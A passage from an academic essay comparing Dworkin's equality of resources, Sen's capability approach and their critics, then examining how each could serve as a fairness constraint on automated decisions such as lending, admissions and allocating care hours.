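where $L$ is how long they work, $H$ is how hard they work as a fraction of their capacity, and $N$ is the most they could contribute in an hour. An official can observe $C$ and $L$, and so work out that someone contributes, say, $20 an hour. But this person could be working at half of a $40 capacity or a fifth of a $100 capacity. If pay depended on $H$, people would also have a reason to hide their talents. Rawls's standard, which looks at income per hour worked, needs neither figure. The same problem affects Dworkin's insurance, since its payouts depend on what claimants could earn.

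Wells (2013), in *Reasoning About Development*, lists Pogge among the critics who dismissed Sen too early because they misread him. On Wells's reading, Sen offers better ways to look at a question for particular purposes rather than a single complete theory. This is plausible, but it only partly answers Pogge, because an official still has to pay Nadia a definite sum.

Setting thresholds answers Pogge's objection better, because an official then has to check only whether Nadia can get about well enough, whatever her other abilities. She can claim a wheelchair without claiming to be worse endowed than her neighbours. The objection is therefore much stronger against equalising whole capability sets than against guaranteeing particular capabilities.

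He also criticises the United Nations' human development index, which Sen helped to create, as it stood in 2002. The index used average life expectancy, so a country where the poorer half lived to 30 and the richer half to 70 scored the same as one where both halves lived to 50. It also rewarded governments for helping the people whose lives were cheapest to lengthen. These faults are serious, but they come from taking averages, which the Alkire–Foster method avoids.

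Pogge admits that his own standard gives no claim of justice to the few adults who could not meet their most basic needs even in the most inclusive society. He thinks others have a strong moral duty to feed, wash and care for them, but he considers it a duty of humanity, which gives them no right to the care.

Pogge tries to make his view more acceptable by imagining six people in a harsh environment. One has a fast metabolism and needs 50% more food than the others, and the extra food takes six hours of labour a day to produce. He tells the others that justice requires each of them to work an extra hour alongside him. Pogge thinks they should help, but doubts that the man can demand it. The demand sounds grasping when everyone is struggling to survive. It sounds much more reasonable when a disabled person in a rich country asks for help with washing. I think it is a real drawback of Pogge's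 view that she would have to rely on other people's sense of humanity.

### Anderson's objection to compensating for luck

Dworkin and Pogge both ask how to share things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes egalitarians who ask this from those who care mainly about equal relationships. Anderson (1999) takes the second position in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, where she attacks the theories she calls luck egalitarianism. These theories compensate people for undeserved bad luck but leave them to bear the results of their choices. She includes Dworkin's theory, along with those of Arneson, Cohen and Roemer.

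Anderson's first objection is that such theories abandon people. In her example, a driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. When the ambulance crew learn that he was at fault and uninsured, they leave him to die by the road. She says that this would be just according to Eric Rakowski, who holds the strictest version of the view. If the driver survived but lost his sight, the view would also allow a post office to turn away his guide dog while admitting the dogs of people born blind.

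Careful people can suffer too. A mother with little money may have to drop some of her insurance to buy food for her children. People who look after relatives also do badly, because on the strict view they have chosen a way of life that pays little. Anderson calls this "egalitarianism for egoists alone".

Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, replies that none of the philosophers Anderson names would leave the driver to die. Dworkin, for instance, thinks that a decent society protects people against major mistakes. It will treat the driver whatever he has done, so it should tax everyone in advance for health care. Otherwise, careful people would have to pay for careless ones. Anderson objects that by making this insurance compulsory, the state tells citizens they are too stupid to run their own lives. Knight answers that it is compulsory in order to be fair to those who would otherwise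 end up paying. This is a good answer to the charge of insult, but he accepts that luck egalitarianism gives way to urgent need in such cases. He therefore concedes that something other than luck and choice explains why the driver should live.

Knight also accepts that luck egalitarians have not fully dealt with feminist criticisms of markets. He suggests that they could support paying carers for the social value of their work, or extending Dworkin's insurance to cover the risk of being left as a carer. Suppose Maya and Daniel had agreed, before they knew which of them the family would expect to provide the care, that the other would pay the carer £200 a week. Each would then have £600 for 40 hours of work, paid or unpaid. This would equalise their incomes, but Maya would still have half a career, so it doesn't fully answer Pierik and Robeyns.

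Arneson (1999) gives up the strict view. He would give priority to people who are badly off, but somewhat less if they are responsible for it. In his example, a park rescue team can save only one of three groups: schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard, experienced climbers who knowingly took a hard route, or drunken tourists who ignored the rangers' warnings. He thinks the children have the strongest claim and the tourists a weaker one. On this view, the driver's fault might count against him if another patient needed the same bed, but it would not justify leaving him by the road if the bed were free.

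Anderson's second objection is that compensation for bad luck insults the people who receive it, since they have to claim it on the basis that they are inferior to others. Knight replies that someone who thinks "it could have been me" has no reason to feel superior. He adds that a government could withhold payments, such as compensation for ugliness, when the shame would do more harm than the money did good. Anderson also argues that Dworkin's buyers might not bother to insure against very rare disabilities. Knight rejects this because cover is cheaper for rarer conditions. If one person in a million had a condition, cover of £30,000 a year would cost 3p.

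Pogge points out that Anderson's ideal, which guarantees everyone the capabilities of an equal citizen, doesn't remove the risk of insult. Her state would give wheelchairs to people who can't walk, and might pay for plastic surgery for people who can't appear in public without shame because of their looks. It would have to tell them why they were getting this help. Arneson adds that her theory gives no weight to inequality above the threshold. If a tax must fall either on people just above it or on people far above it, her principle gives no reason to choose one group over the other, whereas most egalitarians would tax the richer group.

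Anderson's objections are strongest against theories that make all help depend on luck. Dworkin's theory is vulnerable to them where it relies on people having had the chance to insure. Sen's is less vulnerable, because someone can lack a capability whether or not they are to blame, but he still has to say how much past choices should count.

### Five cases

The table shows whether the person in each case has a claim of justice to help.

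| Case | Equality of resources | Equality of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | Yes, up to the cover an average buyer would want, because physical powers are resources | Yes, because the person can't do what others can, though other values may limit the cost |
| Low talent | Yes, up to the income an average buyer would insure, because the market value of talent is a matter of luck | Yes, if low earnings or poor schooling leave the person less able to live as others do |
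| Expensive taste | No, because satisfying it would take more than an equal share, unless it is a craving the person would rather not have | No, because the person has the same basic abilities as others, unless the list includes happiness |
| Failed gamble | No, if the person could have declined the risk or insured against it; a rescue needs some other justification | Not for the lost money itself, but yes if the person now lacks a basic capability, unless past choices cancel the claim |
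| Caring norm | Yes, if the norm counts as prejudice; otherwise the lower income looks like a choice | Yes, because the norm removes options that equally talented people have |

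## Resource equality as a constraint on automated decisions

Dworkin's ideal compares people's total shares of resources over their whole lives, but a bank's software decides only whether one person gets one loan. Any rule for automated decisions based on his ideal has to account for this difference in scope.

Looking at a single good can suggest inequality where there is none or hide inequality that exists. If Ann buys all the eggs and Ben buys all the claret, someone who counts only eggs will see inequality, although their overall shares are equal. A bank that lends £5,000 to everyone who asks treats an heir to a fortune and a child of poor parents alike, but leaves their overall shares as unequal as before.

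*Relative notions of fairness* distinguishes three views of equality of opportunity. On the narrow view, a decision maker should treat people alike if they are alike now in the ways that matter to the decision. The broad view concerns whether society as a whole lets people of similar ability and ambition achieve similar success, rather than whether any particular decision is fair. On the middle view, a decision maker should treat some people alike despite their current differences, because those differences come from something that ought to be discounted, such as past injustice.

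Dworkin's ideal has the same scope as the broad view, though he would also correct for differences in ability. A bank can't achieve that, but it could follow the middle view and discount disadvantages that its applicants did not choose. Computer scientists have borrowed two of the ideas this would need: the envy test and the division between circumstances and responsibility traits.

### Envy between groups

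Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, applied the envy test to systems that use a different rule for each group. Let $B_a(h)$ be the share of group $a$ that a rule $h$ would approve, and let $h_a$ be the rule that the system uses for that group. The system gives preferred treatment if, for every pair of groups,

$$B_a(h_a) \ge B_a(h_b)$$

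Resource equality here means that no group would get more approvals if it were judged by another group's rule. Suppose a bank judges group $a$ mainly by income and group $b$ mainly by time in their current job, and approves 60% of $a$ and 30% of $b$. If it swapped the rules, it would approve only 40% of $a$ and 20% of $b$. Neither group would gain from the swap, so the bank satisfies the constraint, even though it approves $a$ twice as often as $b$.

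Using a separate decision rule for each group can benefit both groups. In an example from Zafar and colleagues, one feature predicts outcomes well for women and another does so for men. The most accurate single rule rejects every man. Separate rules are more accurate, and they approve more men and more women than the best single rule that approves both at the same rate.

However, the single rule that rejects every man also satisfies preferred treatment, because no group can envy another's rule when everyone faces the same one. A second condition, preferred impact, requires each group to get at least as many approvals as it would under a chosen rule that satisfies demographic parity. This excludes the rule that rejects every man if the parity rule approves any men. But a rule that rejects everybody also satisfies demographic parity, so how strict preferred impact is depends on which parity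 rule is chosen for the comparison.

Preferred treatment also differs from Dworkin's test in what people compare. Dworkin's survivors ask whether they would rather have someone else's bundle. Under preferred treatment, the members of group $b$ imagine facing group $a$'s rule with their own incomes and work histories. If they have low incomes because employers shut them out of good jobs, both rules may reject them, and the test will detect no envy.

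*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) reports that Ustun, Liu and Parkes later split people into groups by several protected attributes at once, and that Hossain and colleagues allowed groups defined in any way. Smaller groups bring the test closer to individuals, but they don't change what people compare.

Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, call an algorithm envy-free if nobody awaiting a decision would rather belong to the other group. They proved that if the decision is yes or no, and people in both groups want the same things, an envy-free algorithm must have equal error rates for the two groups. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, and the same must hold among people who would not repay.

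Someone who would default can't complain that a reliable borrower has a better chance of getting a loan. Under this version of the test, people are responsible for their behaviour but not for their group. Dworkin would also want to know why someone would default, since illness and gambling can have the same effect on a repayment record.

### Envy between individuals

Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, dispensed with groups. Their classifier may give each person $x$ a lottery $h(x)$, such as a 70% chance of seeing one advertisement and a 30% chance of seeing another. If $u(x,h(x))$ is the expected value of the lottery to that person, the classifier is envy-free when, for every $x$ and $x'$,

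$$u(x,h(x)) \ge u(x,h(x'))$$

Bob may get a credit card with worse terms than Alice's and still not envy her, because the rewards on his card suit him better. Balcan and colleagues add that he may prefer his own card because he does not qualify for hers. Dworkin would be less comfortable with that reason, since Bob may fail to qualify only because he is poor.

Unlike the eggs and claret, these outcomes need not run out, since a website can show the same advertisement to everyone. Giving each user their favourite outcome is therefore always envy-free. The constraint matters because the company may earn more by showing users something else.

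A company can check for envy only among people whose preferences it knows, so the main question in the paper is whether a classifier that is envy-free for a sample will also be envy-free for people outside it. In general it won't be. Dividing the range of each of $q$ features into quarters gives $4^q$ kinds of people. If a coin toss decides which of two outcomes each kind prefers, knowing the preferences of half the kinds reveals nothing about the rest. With 10 features, the company could study 524,288 people and still almost certainly leave substantial envy in at least 4% of pairs.

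The result is much better for simple classifiers. If the company mixes $m$ rules from a family with Natarajan dimension $d$, the sample it needs grows roughly in proportion to $dm^2$. The Natarajan dimension measures how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of people for whom the rules could produce every combination of outcomes, when each person has two possible outcomes. For rules that add up 10 weighted features and choose the outcome with the highest score, the dimension is at most 10. The theorem greatly reduces the number of people whose preferences the company has to learn, but the company still needs a way to learn them. Balcan and colleagues suggest using click rates on advertisements as a proxy.

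### When everyone wants the same thing

If everybody wants a loan, individual envy-freeness requires giving every applicant the same chance of approval, regardless of who would repay. Otherwise, an applicant with a 40% chance would prefer the position of one with a 70% chance. Balcan and colleagues accept that this requirement would be unreasonable for loans, or for decisions about whether an offender is likely to reoffend.

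Of the bank's 200 applicants, 90 would repay. If it made 90 loans by lottery, only about 40 would go to people who would repay.

Dworkin's auction avoids this because it distributes many goods at once. Everyone on the island may want the best field, but the survivor who buys it has fewer shells left for everything else, and the others may prefer what they bought instead. A bank controls only one good and has nothing else to offer the people it rejects, so the envy test requires a lottery.

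The test is more useful where preferences differ. Suppose a job site can show each user an advertisement for day shifts or one for night shifts. The test requires that everyone who prefers days have the same chance of seeing the day advertisement, and at least as high a chance as anyone who prefers nights. The site can still treat the two groups very differently.

School places are similar because families may want different schools, although some schools will be popular with nearly everyone. *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets* (2025) studies envy between groups when places can't be split. It starts from an envy-free division that allows fractions of a place, then rounds the fractions to whole places. The result is approximately envy-free, meaning no group could gain more than a limited amount by taking places given to another group.

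Mendez and Kampik (2026) state in *The AR Fairness Metamodel* that group fairness, which they define by comparing group averages, rules out envy between people who differ only in a protected attribute. One of their examples seems to contradict this. Two groups of three people apply for a loan, and two people in each group have an attribute that is essential for the loan. The lender accepts two people from each group, so group fairness holds. But the unqualified applicant in the first group gets a loan and the one in the second does not, although they differ only in the protected attribute.

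Averages can't rule out envy between two individuals. Mendez and Kampik also show that individual fairness rules out envy among people who are alike in the relevant attributes. This follows almost directly from the definition, since individual fairness requires giving such people the same decision.

### Unequal starting positions

One way to widen the scope is to include what people already have. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, give each person $i$ a starting level of utility $b_i$. If $X_i$ is the bundle that person $i$ receives, they do not envy person $k$ when

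$$b_i + u_i(X_i) \ge b_k + u_i(X_k)$$

They also treat cases where $k$ receives nothing as envy-free, because a large initial gap could otherwise make the test impossible to pass.

For indivisible goods, Budish's weaker version of the test ignores one item in the other person's bundle. A division that passes this version always exists when starting positions are ignored, but may not exist when they are counted. For example, no division of four identical items passes if Lena starts with 1 and values each item at 3, while Max starts with 10 and values each item at 10.

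- If Max gets two items or more, Lena has at most 7. Even ignoring one of his items, she would put his position at 13 or more.
- If Max gets one item and Lena three, he has 20, but he values her position at 21 after ignoring one of her items.
- If Lena gets all four, Max has 10 and values her position at 31.

Boehmer and Kreisel proved that deciding whether an acceptable division exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They therefore propose a weaker standard that a simple procedure can always meet. In this procedure, the people who start lowest take turns choosing items, and others join only when everyone already choosing has caught up with them.

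The motivating case is ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers. It can call only a limited number of mothers each week, and it wants to prioritise the least engaged so that different groups end up equally engaged. This rule accounts for some of the inequality that existed before the decision.

However, the rule departs from Dworkin in two ways. It requires starting positions to be known and comparable between people, whereas his auction avoids such comparisons. Priority also does not depend on why someone starts behind, so a person who gambled away an inheritance gets the same priority as one who was born poor. Boehmer and Kreisel accurately describe their aim as equality of outcome.

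### Treating a variable as effort

A system can distinguish these two people only if it represents responsibility. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) showed that existing fairness measures already rest on assumptions about responsibility. Each measure treats one quantity as effort, which includes everything for which people are held responsible, and another as the benefit. It then requires people who make the same effort to have the same prospects, whatever their group.

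| Measure | What counts as effort | What counts as the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | Getting the loan |
| Equal error rates | Whether the person would repay | Getting the loan |
| Equal predictive values | The lender's decision | Repaying the loan |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The size of the lender's error |

Equal predictive values means that, of the people a lender approves, the share who would repay is the same in each group, and so is the share of rejected applicants who would repay.

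The table makes the moral assumptions behind these criteria easier to see. Equal error rates treat everyone who would default as equally responsible for it, including someone who is about to lose a job through illness. Demographic parity treats everyone as equally deserving, including the gambler. Equal accuracy, oddly, counts a mistake that helps an applicant the same as one that harms them.

It also seems odd to count the lender's own decision as effort. Heidari and colleagues defend the idea with the example of drunk drivers, whom the law punishes for the risk they take whether or not they crash. This defence works when a prediction depends on people's choices, but a credit score may also depend on things they did not choose.

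The choice between measures matters because they can conflict. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that grades essays A or B for two groups of 303 students each. In both groups, two-thirds of the A grades are correct, and so are two-thirds of the B grades. But in the first group only 2 of the 102 essays that deserve an A receive one, compared with 200 of 201 in the second. No system can equalise both predictive values and error rates across groups unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same proportion of deserving cases.

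Heidari and colleagues regard this conflict as a disagreement about what people are responsible for. Usually at most one of the two assumptions is acceptable, so there is no need to satisfy both measures. This helps in choosing between the measures, though Dworkin would often reject both assumptions.

Loi and colleagues left the assumption open. Let $J$ be whatever justifies unequal outcomes, such as need or responsibility, let $U$ be the benefit, and let $G$ be a person's group. Fair equality of chances requires, for every $j$ and every pair of groups $g$ and $g'$,

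$$E(U \mid G=g, J=j) = E(U \mid G=g', J=j)$$

Suppose a city gives cash to keep children in school. If the money is the benefit and being likely to drop out justifies receiving it, the formula requires equal error rates. In principle, the formula could also express Dworkin's ideal, with $J$ representing people's ambitions and $U$ the resources they receive.

The constraint would still cover only part of what Dworkin wanted. He thinks bad brute luck matters whether or not other people notice it, but $G$ includes only socially salient groups, such as races or sexes, that affect how people treat each other in many areas of life. Someone with an obscure illness or little talent may not belong to any such group. If a lender rejects them because of the illness or lack of talent, Loi and colleagues would call the outcome unjust, but not necessarily the procedure unfair.

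The formula also needs a separate theory to define $J$. Loi and colleagues present the formula only as a necessary condition of fairness, and a lottery satisfies it however $J$ is defined.

### Selecting a third of the applicants

Heidari and colleagues also describe a version that follows Roemer's algorithm and compares people by their rank within their own group. Suppose a college has 40 places and receives 60 applications from each of two groups. Scores in the first group are spread evenly from 40 to 100, and in the second from 20 to 80. A single cut-off of 70 fills the places, accepting 30 people from the first group (50%) and 10 from the second (17%). The rank rule accepts the top third of each group, or 20 people from each, using cut-offs of 80 and 60. Ten people in the first group who scored between 70 and 80 lose their places to ten in the second who scored between 60 and 70.

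The rank rule therefore amounts to demographic parity, with the highest scorers chosen within each group. It treats the whole 20-point gap between the groups as due to circumstances. If we thought only half the gap was due to circumstances, we would add 10 points to each score in the second group, which would give cut-offs of 75 and 65.

| Part of the gap due to circumstances | Cut-offs | Accepted from each group | Average score of those accepted |
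|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 and 70 | 50% and 17% | 82.5 |
| Half | 75 and 65 | 42% and 25% | 81.9 |
| All | 80 and 60 | 33% and 33% | 80 |

We can't tell from the scores which row is right. A gap could come from bad schools, different ambitions, or both, and Dworkin would treat these explanations differently.

Within each group, the rank rule makes the opposite assumption, that every difference in score comes from effort. Suppose half of the first group come from rich families and score between 70 and 100, while the other half come from poor families and score between 40 and 70. If the college treats these halves as separate types, the cut-offs become 90 for the rich half, 60 for the poor half and 60 for the second group. A poor applicant from the first group with a score of 65 now gets a place, and a rich one with 85 loses theirs.

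If a place is worth the same to everyone, Roemer's algorithm requires only that people of equal rank within their groups have equal chances. Taking the top third of each group meets this requirement, but so would taking the bottom third or holding a lottery. The college takes the top third because it wants students with high scores or thinks effort deserves a reward, and neither reason comes from the algorithm.

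Heidari and colleagues turned the idea into a method for training software, but left out effort. Their method maximises the average benefit of the worst-off group, subject to a limit on prediction errors. They chose this rule, which is Van de gaer's rather than Roemer's, because it is simpler to compute.

The researchers tested the method on crime predictions for 1,994 American communities. An older method that evened out errors between groups left the worst-off group with a much lower average benefit. But the researchers invented the formulas for benefit as an illustration, so the test shows that such harm is possible but not how common it is.

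Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for a wide range of group fairness measures, the best compromises between fairness and the decision maker's goals use a separate cut-off for each group. With some measures, the best compromise can mean choosing the people who are less likely to succeed. In one example, a learning method that had no access to the protected attribute still produced group-specific cut-offs. Zafar and colleagues point out that the law often prohibits openly using different rules for different groups, so a college that adopted cut-offs of 80 and 60 might have to defend them in court.

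The rank rule also assumes that scores are equally informative in both groups. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) considers cases where they are not. A city may have detailed records on children from some schools and very little on others. If it fills a special programme with the children who have the highest predicted ability, nearly all of them may come from the well-documented schools, even if the other schools have just as many gifted children.

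Requiring equal true positive rates can overcorrect for this. In extreme cases, nearly all the places go to the group the city knows least about, where it can hardly tell who is gifted. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose maximising the product of the groups' benefits instead, and prove that this limits how many successful selections the city gives up. A similar product picked out the middle division between Ann and Ben, but this one balances benefits between groups, and individuals do not choose anything.

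### What the translations leave out

None of these methods measures a person's share by its opportunity cost, as Dworkin's auction does. A loan system may account for the risk to the bank, but it does not reduce the applicant's claim on housing or health care. An equivalent of the auction would need one budget that covered all these decisions, as the tokens at Wharton cover all of a student's courses.

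The methods also have no counterpart to hypothetical insurance, which often gives people less than full compensation. The rank rule removes the whole gap between types, while a single cut-off removes none of it. A college could choose something in between, but it could not tell from the data how much insurance an average buyer would want.

Ambition is also missing from the data. A bank's records may show that someone earns little, but not whether they chose poorly paid work they love, couldn't get anything better, or lost a business by taking a risk they could have declined. Dworkin would treat these cases differently. Repayment can't be used to measure ambition, because it also depends on wealth, health and luck.

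Even a bank with perfect records might not be able to work out from Dworkin's theory what to do. If everyone already had a fair share, including any insurance payout they were due, the bank could use a single cut-off without making anyone's share unfair. In practice, many applicants have less than a fair share, but it doesn't follow that the bank should make up the difference. A loan may leave someone who can't repay it worse off, a risk that a tax-funded benefit would not carry. Dworkin's protection against discrimination applies to the bank more directly, because it limits how a lender may treat an applicant regardless of the rest of that person's share.

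## Capability equality as a constraint on automated decisions

Most fairness constraints in machine learning compare how often people receive something, such as a loan, a college place or a correct prediction. A constraint based on equal capability would compare what people can do with what they receive. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) argues that the usual constraints have the same flaw Sen found in Rawls's theory, and that this disadvantages disabled people.

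### The resource critique of fair machine learning

Lundgard thinks the usual constraints resemble resource-based theories because both rely on a single number, which measures a means to what people want instead of the thing itself. A single number has the advantage of publicity, since anyone can check it and see who has more, but it doesn't reflect differences between people or in the conditions they live in.

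One of Lundgard's examples is a job site that sends application tests to promising candidates. Suppose the site tries to make up for past discrimination by sending more tests to disabled people. Many blind candidates use a screen reader, software that turns on-screen text into speech or braille, and most tests don't work well with one, so these candidates gain nothing from receiving more tests they can't read.

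In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues trained software to predict the next word of a text message, using a version of Rawls's difference principle to improve its accuracy for speakers of African-American English. Lundgard points out that some speakers might find this convenient, while others might find it insulting for a phone to imitate their dialect. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they tested the software on anonymous online workers asked to act as if they spoke the dialect.

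A more recent experiment also supports Lundgard, though it had a different purpose. Naser (2025), in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning*, praises Sen's approach but builds only Rawls's into a simulation of 1,500 job applicants. The invented data penalised women, among others, so rejecting a woman was usually the "correct" prediction. An ordinary model therefore predicted correctly for 84% of women but only 62% of men. Under a rule that helps the groups with the lowest accuracy, men are then among the worst off. When Naser adjusted the model by such a rule, the share of men it selected rose by 17 percentage points.

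These cases show how easily designers can pick a bad measure, but a standard measure may still detect the problem. Suppose 100 blind and 100 sighted people apply for jobs, 40 in each group are suitable, and everyone gets the same test. Of the suitable candidates, 36 sighted people pass but only 10 blind people do. Counting tests shows no inequality, but the true positive rate is 90% for sighted people and 25% for blind people.

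But to calculate those rates, the employer must know who is blind and have some way of judging suitability other than the test. If its records class everyone who failed the test as unsuitable, both rates will be 100% and the data won't show the barrier. So Lundgard's critique is right about many systems in use, but the fault often lies in how they define success.

The critique is also weaker against Dworkin, whom Lundgard groups with Rawls, because Dworkin counts physical powers as resources. Lundgard accepts that the measures used in machine learning are much narrower than Rawls's list of primary goods, and that a fuller version of Rawls's theory might do better.

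The job site could instead offer disabled candidates compensation. Lundgard objects that this may be demeaning and may not get them past the barrier, for example if an employer refuses to adapt the workplace. The capability approach also has to transfer resources, since nobody can hand over a capability directly. Unlike equality of resources, however, it requires the site to check whether candidates can complete the test, as well as whether they received it.

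Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, go further, arguing that a fair distribution can leave people in unequal relationships. In their model of a job market, a firm offers a candidate low wages because it expects other firms to do the same. No firm dislikes the candidate or needs to think them less skilled. The market can still satisfy demographic parity, equal error rates, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness by treating everyone equally badly. A capability threshold would detect the problem only if low wages left people unable to do something the threshold covered.

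### When a system benefits or wrongs a person

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) uses Sen's notation to define when an AI system benefits a person and when it wrongs them. As before, $Q_i$ is person $i$'s capability set, and each list of functionings $b$ in it is a life they could lead. The paper adds a separate term for social conditions to Sen's definition.

They then set a minimum level for each basic capability, using Nussbaum's ten as their example. If $r(b)$ lists how much of each basic capability a life provides and $\theta_i$ lists the minimums, the lives that meet every minimum are

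$$Q_i^* = \{\, b \in Q_i : r(b) \ge \theta_i \,\}$$

Everyone is entitled to have at least one such life open to them. The first condition on a system is therefore that it must not make $Q_i^*$ empty. This allows a person to choose a life below the minimum, for instance by working very long hours at a job they love, as long as they could have chosen one that meets it.

The second condition protects people's own plans. Let $v_i(b)$ score a life against each of the goals the person has on reflection, such as a career and a family. London and Heidari keep these scores separate because some people would refuse to trade one goal for another. Let $M_i$ contain the person's best available lives, meaning those that no other available life matches on every goal and beats on at least one. If $Q_i'$ is the person's capability set after the system has acted, then for every $b$ in $M_i$ there must be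 some $b'$ in $Q_i'$ with

$$v_i(b') \ge v_i(b)$$

Benefits can be weak or meaningful. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone gives most people a weak benefit, because it adds an option that hardly matters to their lives. A meaningful benefit improves either a person's basic capabilities or the best lives available to them. For example, software that plans meals and shopping could help someone with a failing memory keep living independently.

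Systems that fall short of this ideal may coerce, deceive, exploit or dominate people, or be unjustifiably paternalistic. London and Heidari would let someone override a competent adult's choice only under four conditions:

- They know what the person would choose if well informed.
- The person is unaware of a fact that would change their mind.
- There is no way to tell them in time.
- The interference costs the person no more than it is worth.

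Pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train meets all four conditions, but stopping the whole train to do so would not.

The second condition causes problems when a system must divide a scarce resource. In the earlier example, Tom and Nadia have 12 units of resources each, but Nadia needs 14 to reach the threshold for mobility and nourishment, so her $Q_i^*$ is empty. Moving 2 units from Tom to Nadia would make one acceptable life possible for her, but Tom could no longer have 6 units each of mobility and nourishment. If he values both, the transfer violates the second condition, even though he stays well above the minimum.

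London and Heidari say that people may pursue their own plans only if they don't infringe other people's basic entitlements, and that limit would presumably justify the transfer. However, their formula has no term for other people. It works best for a product that affects one person at a time, and it would allow a system to benefit two people while widening the gap between them.

The minimums also depend on a person's characteristics. London and Heidari allow lower minimums for people whose disabilities are so profound that they cannot reach the usual level. This avoids promising what nobody can deliver. But a council could misuse it by lowering Nadia's minimum for mobility instead of building a ramp, so someone has to judge whether the usual level is impossible for a person to reach or just expensive to provide.

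London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They do not intend anyone to automate compliance with their conditions, and they expect that doing so would be difficult both ethically and technically.

### Computing what people can do

Other researchers do want to compute capabilities. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) proposes simulating homelessness policies in Barcelona, where the number of people sleeping rough rose from 658 in 2008 to 1,063 in 2022. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a person moves between situations by taking actions, each with some probability of success.

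In the simulation, capabilities are the actions open to a person, and conversion factors determine how likely each action is to succeed. Needs and values act as rewards, which determine which actions the person chooses. The simulation would evaluate a policy by the actions it makes possible. It would need a minimum probability for counting an action as possible, since an action with a 5% chance of success is hardly a real option.

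A measure by Heitzig and Potham, intended for robots that plan around people, keeps the probabilities. As *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains, it asks how likely a person would be to attain a goal if they pursued it. Let $S_g$ be the situations in which goal $g$ is met, and let $\pi_g$ be the way the person would act in pursuit of it. In the simplest version, their capability in situation $s$ is

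$$P(\text{reach } S_g \text{ before the process ends} \mid s, \pi_g)$$

Suppose a café is upstairs and the lift works on 8 days out of 10. Nadia cannot climb stairs, so her capability to reach the café is 0.8, while Tom's is 1, even if neither of them drinks coffee. The measure therefore includes the unused options that surveys miss. However, $\pi_g$ is only the robot's model of how the person would act. If Nadia can climb stairs in that model, her score will also be 1.

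*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) measures whether AI models recognise such obstacles. Each scenario specifies a person's conversion factors and tests whether the model gives advice that the person could follow. The benchmark assesses the model's advice, not the person's capability, but a model that did badly on it would be a poor choice for estimating anyone's conversion factors.

Two measures described earlier could also help. Parikh suggests generally helping the people whose capabilities have the lowest value, but leaves the details to later work. Boehmer and Kreisel compare people by their utilities, but a care agency could use estimates of capability instead.

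None of these measures makes equal capability a condition that an allocation must meet, but such a condition is easy to write down.

### Dividing 30 hours of care

Suppose a care agency's software divides $H$ hours a week among its clients. Client $i$ gets $h_i$ hours, and each hour adds $\alpha_i$ units to what they can do, such as washing, cooking and going out. The agency doesn't know $\alpha_i$, the client's conversion rate, so it uses an estimate, $\hat\alpha_i$. Equal capability, with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, requires

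$$\sum_i h_i \le H \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\hat\alpha_i h_i - \hat\alpha_k h_k| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } k$$

The alternative is a threshold $\tau$ that everyone must reach:

$$\sum_i h_i \le H \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\alpha_i h_i \ge \tau \ \text{ for every } i$$

To keep the formulas simple, we assume that clients can do none of these things without care, and that the agency has already decided how to combine different capabilities into one number.

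Let Grace and Hugh share 30 hours. Grace's conversion rate is 1. Hugh's is 0.5, because every task takes him twice as long.

| Rule | Hours for Grace and Hugh | Capability of Grace and Hugh | Total capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total capability | 30 and 0 | 30 and 0 | 30 |
| Equal hours | 15 and 15 | 15 and 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Capability within 3 units | 12 and 18 | 12 and 9 | 21 |
| Equal capability | 10 and 20 | 10 and 10 | 20 |
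| Equal capability, with Hugh's rate wrongly estimated at 0.25 | 6 and 24 | 6 and 12 | 18 |

Equal hours leave Hugh with half as much capability as Grace. Giving him 20 hours and her 10 makes them equal. But if the agency wrongly estimates his rate at 0.25, perhaps because it assessed him just after he broke a hip, it will give him 24 hours. The software will then show both of them at 6 units of capability, although Hugh will actually have 12.

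Giving equal hours is the same as assuming that both rates are equal, so the possibility of error is not in itself a reason to go back to equal hours. In this example, any estimate of Hugh's rate above 0.2 and below 1 produces a smaller gap than equal hours do. A rough estimate can therefore be better than none, though a very bad one is worse.

The constraint doesn't determine an allocation by itself. Giving nobody any care would satisfy it, so the agency also needs a goal, such as making the total as large as possible. Strict equality also leaves everyone with very little when one person's conversion rate is tiny. If Hugh's rate were 0.05, he would get more than 28 of the 30 hours, and each client would end up with only 1.4 units.

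Some mistakes do less harm under a threshold rule. If the threshold is 6 units, Grace needs 6 hours and Hugh needs 12, which leaves 12 hours to spare. If the agency wrongly estimates Hugh's rate at 0.25, both still reach the threshold, because the budget is just large enough to cover the error. An overestimate is more dangerous. If the agency thinks Hugh's rate is 0.75, it may give him only 8 hours, leaving him with 4 units.

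The agency can protect against this by planning for the lowest plausible rate. If it knows only that Hugh's rate is between 0.4 and 0.6, it can guarantee each client about 8.6 units by giving Hugh 21.4 hours. If it knew his rate was exactly 0.5, it could guarantee each client 10 units.

### Who chooses the capabilities

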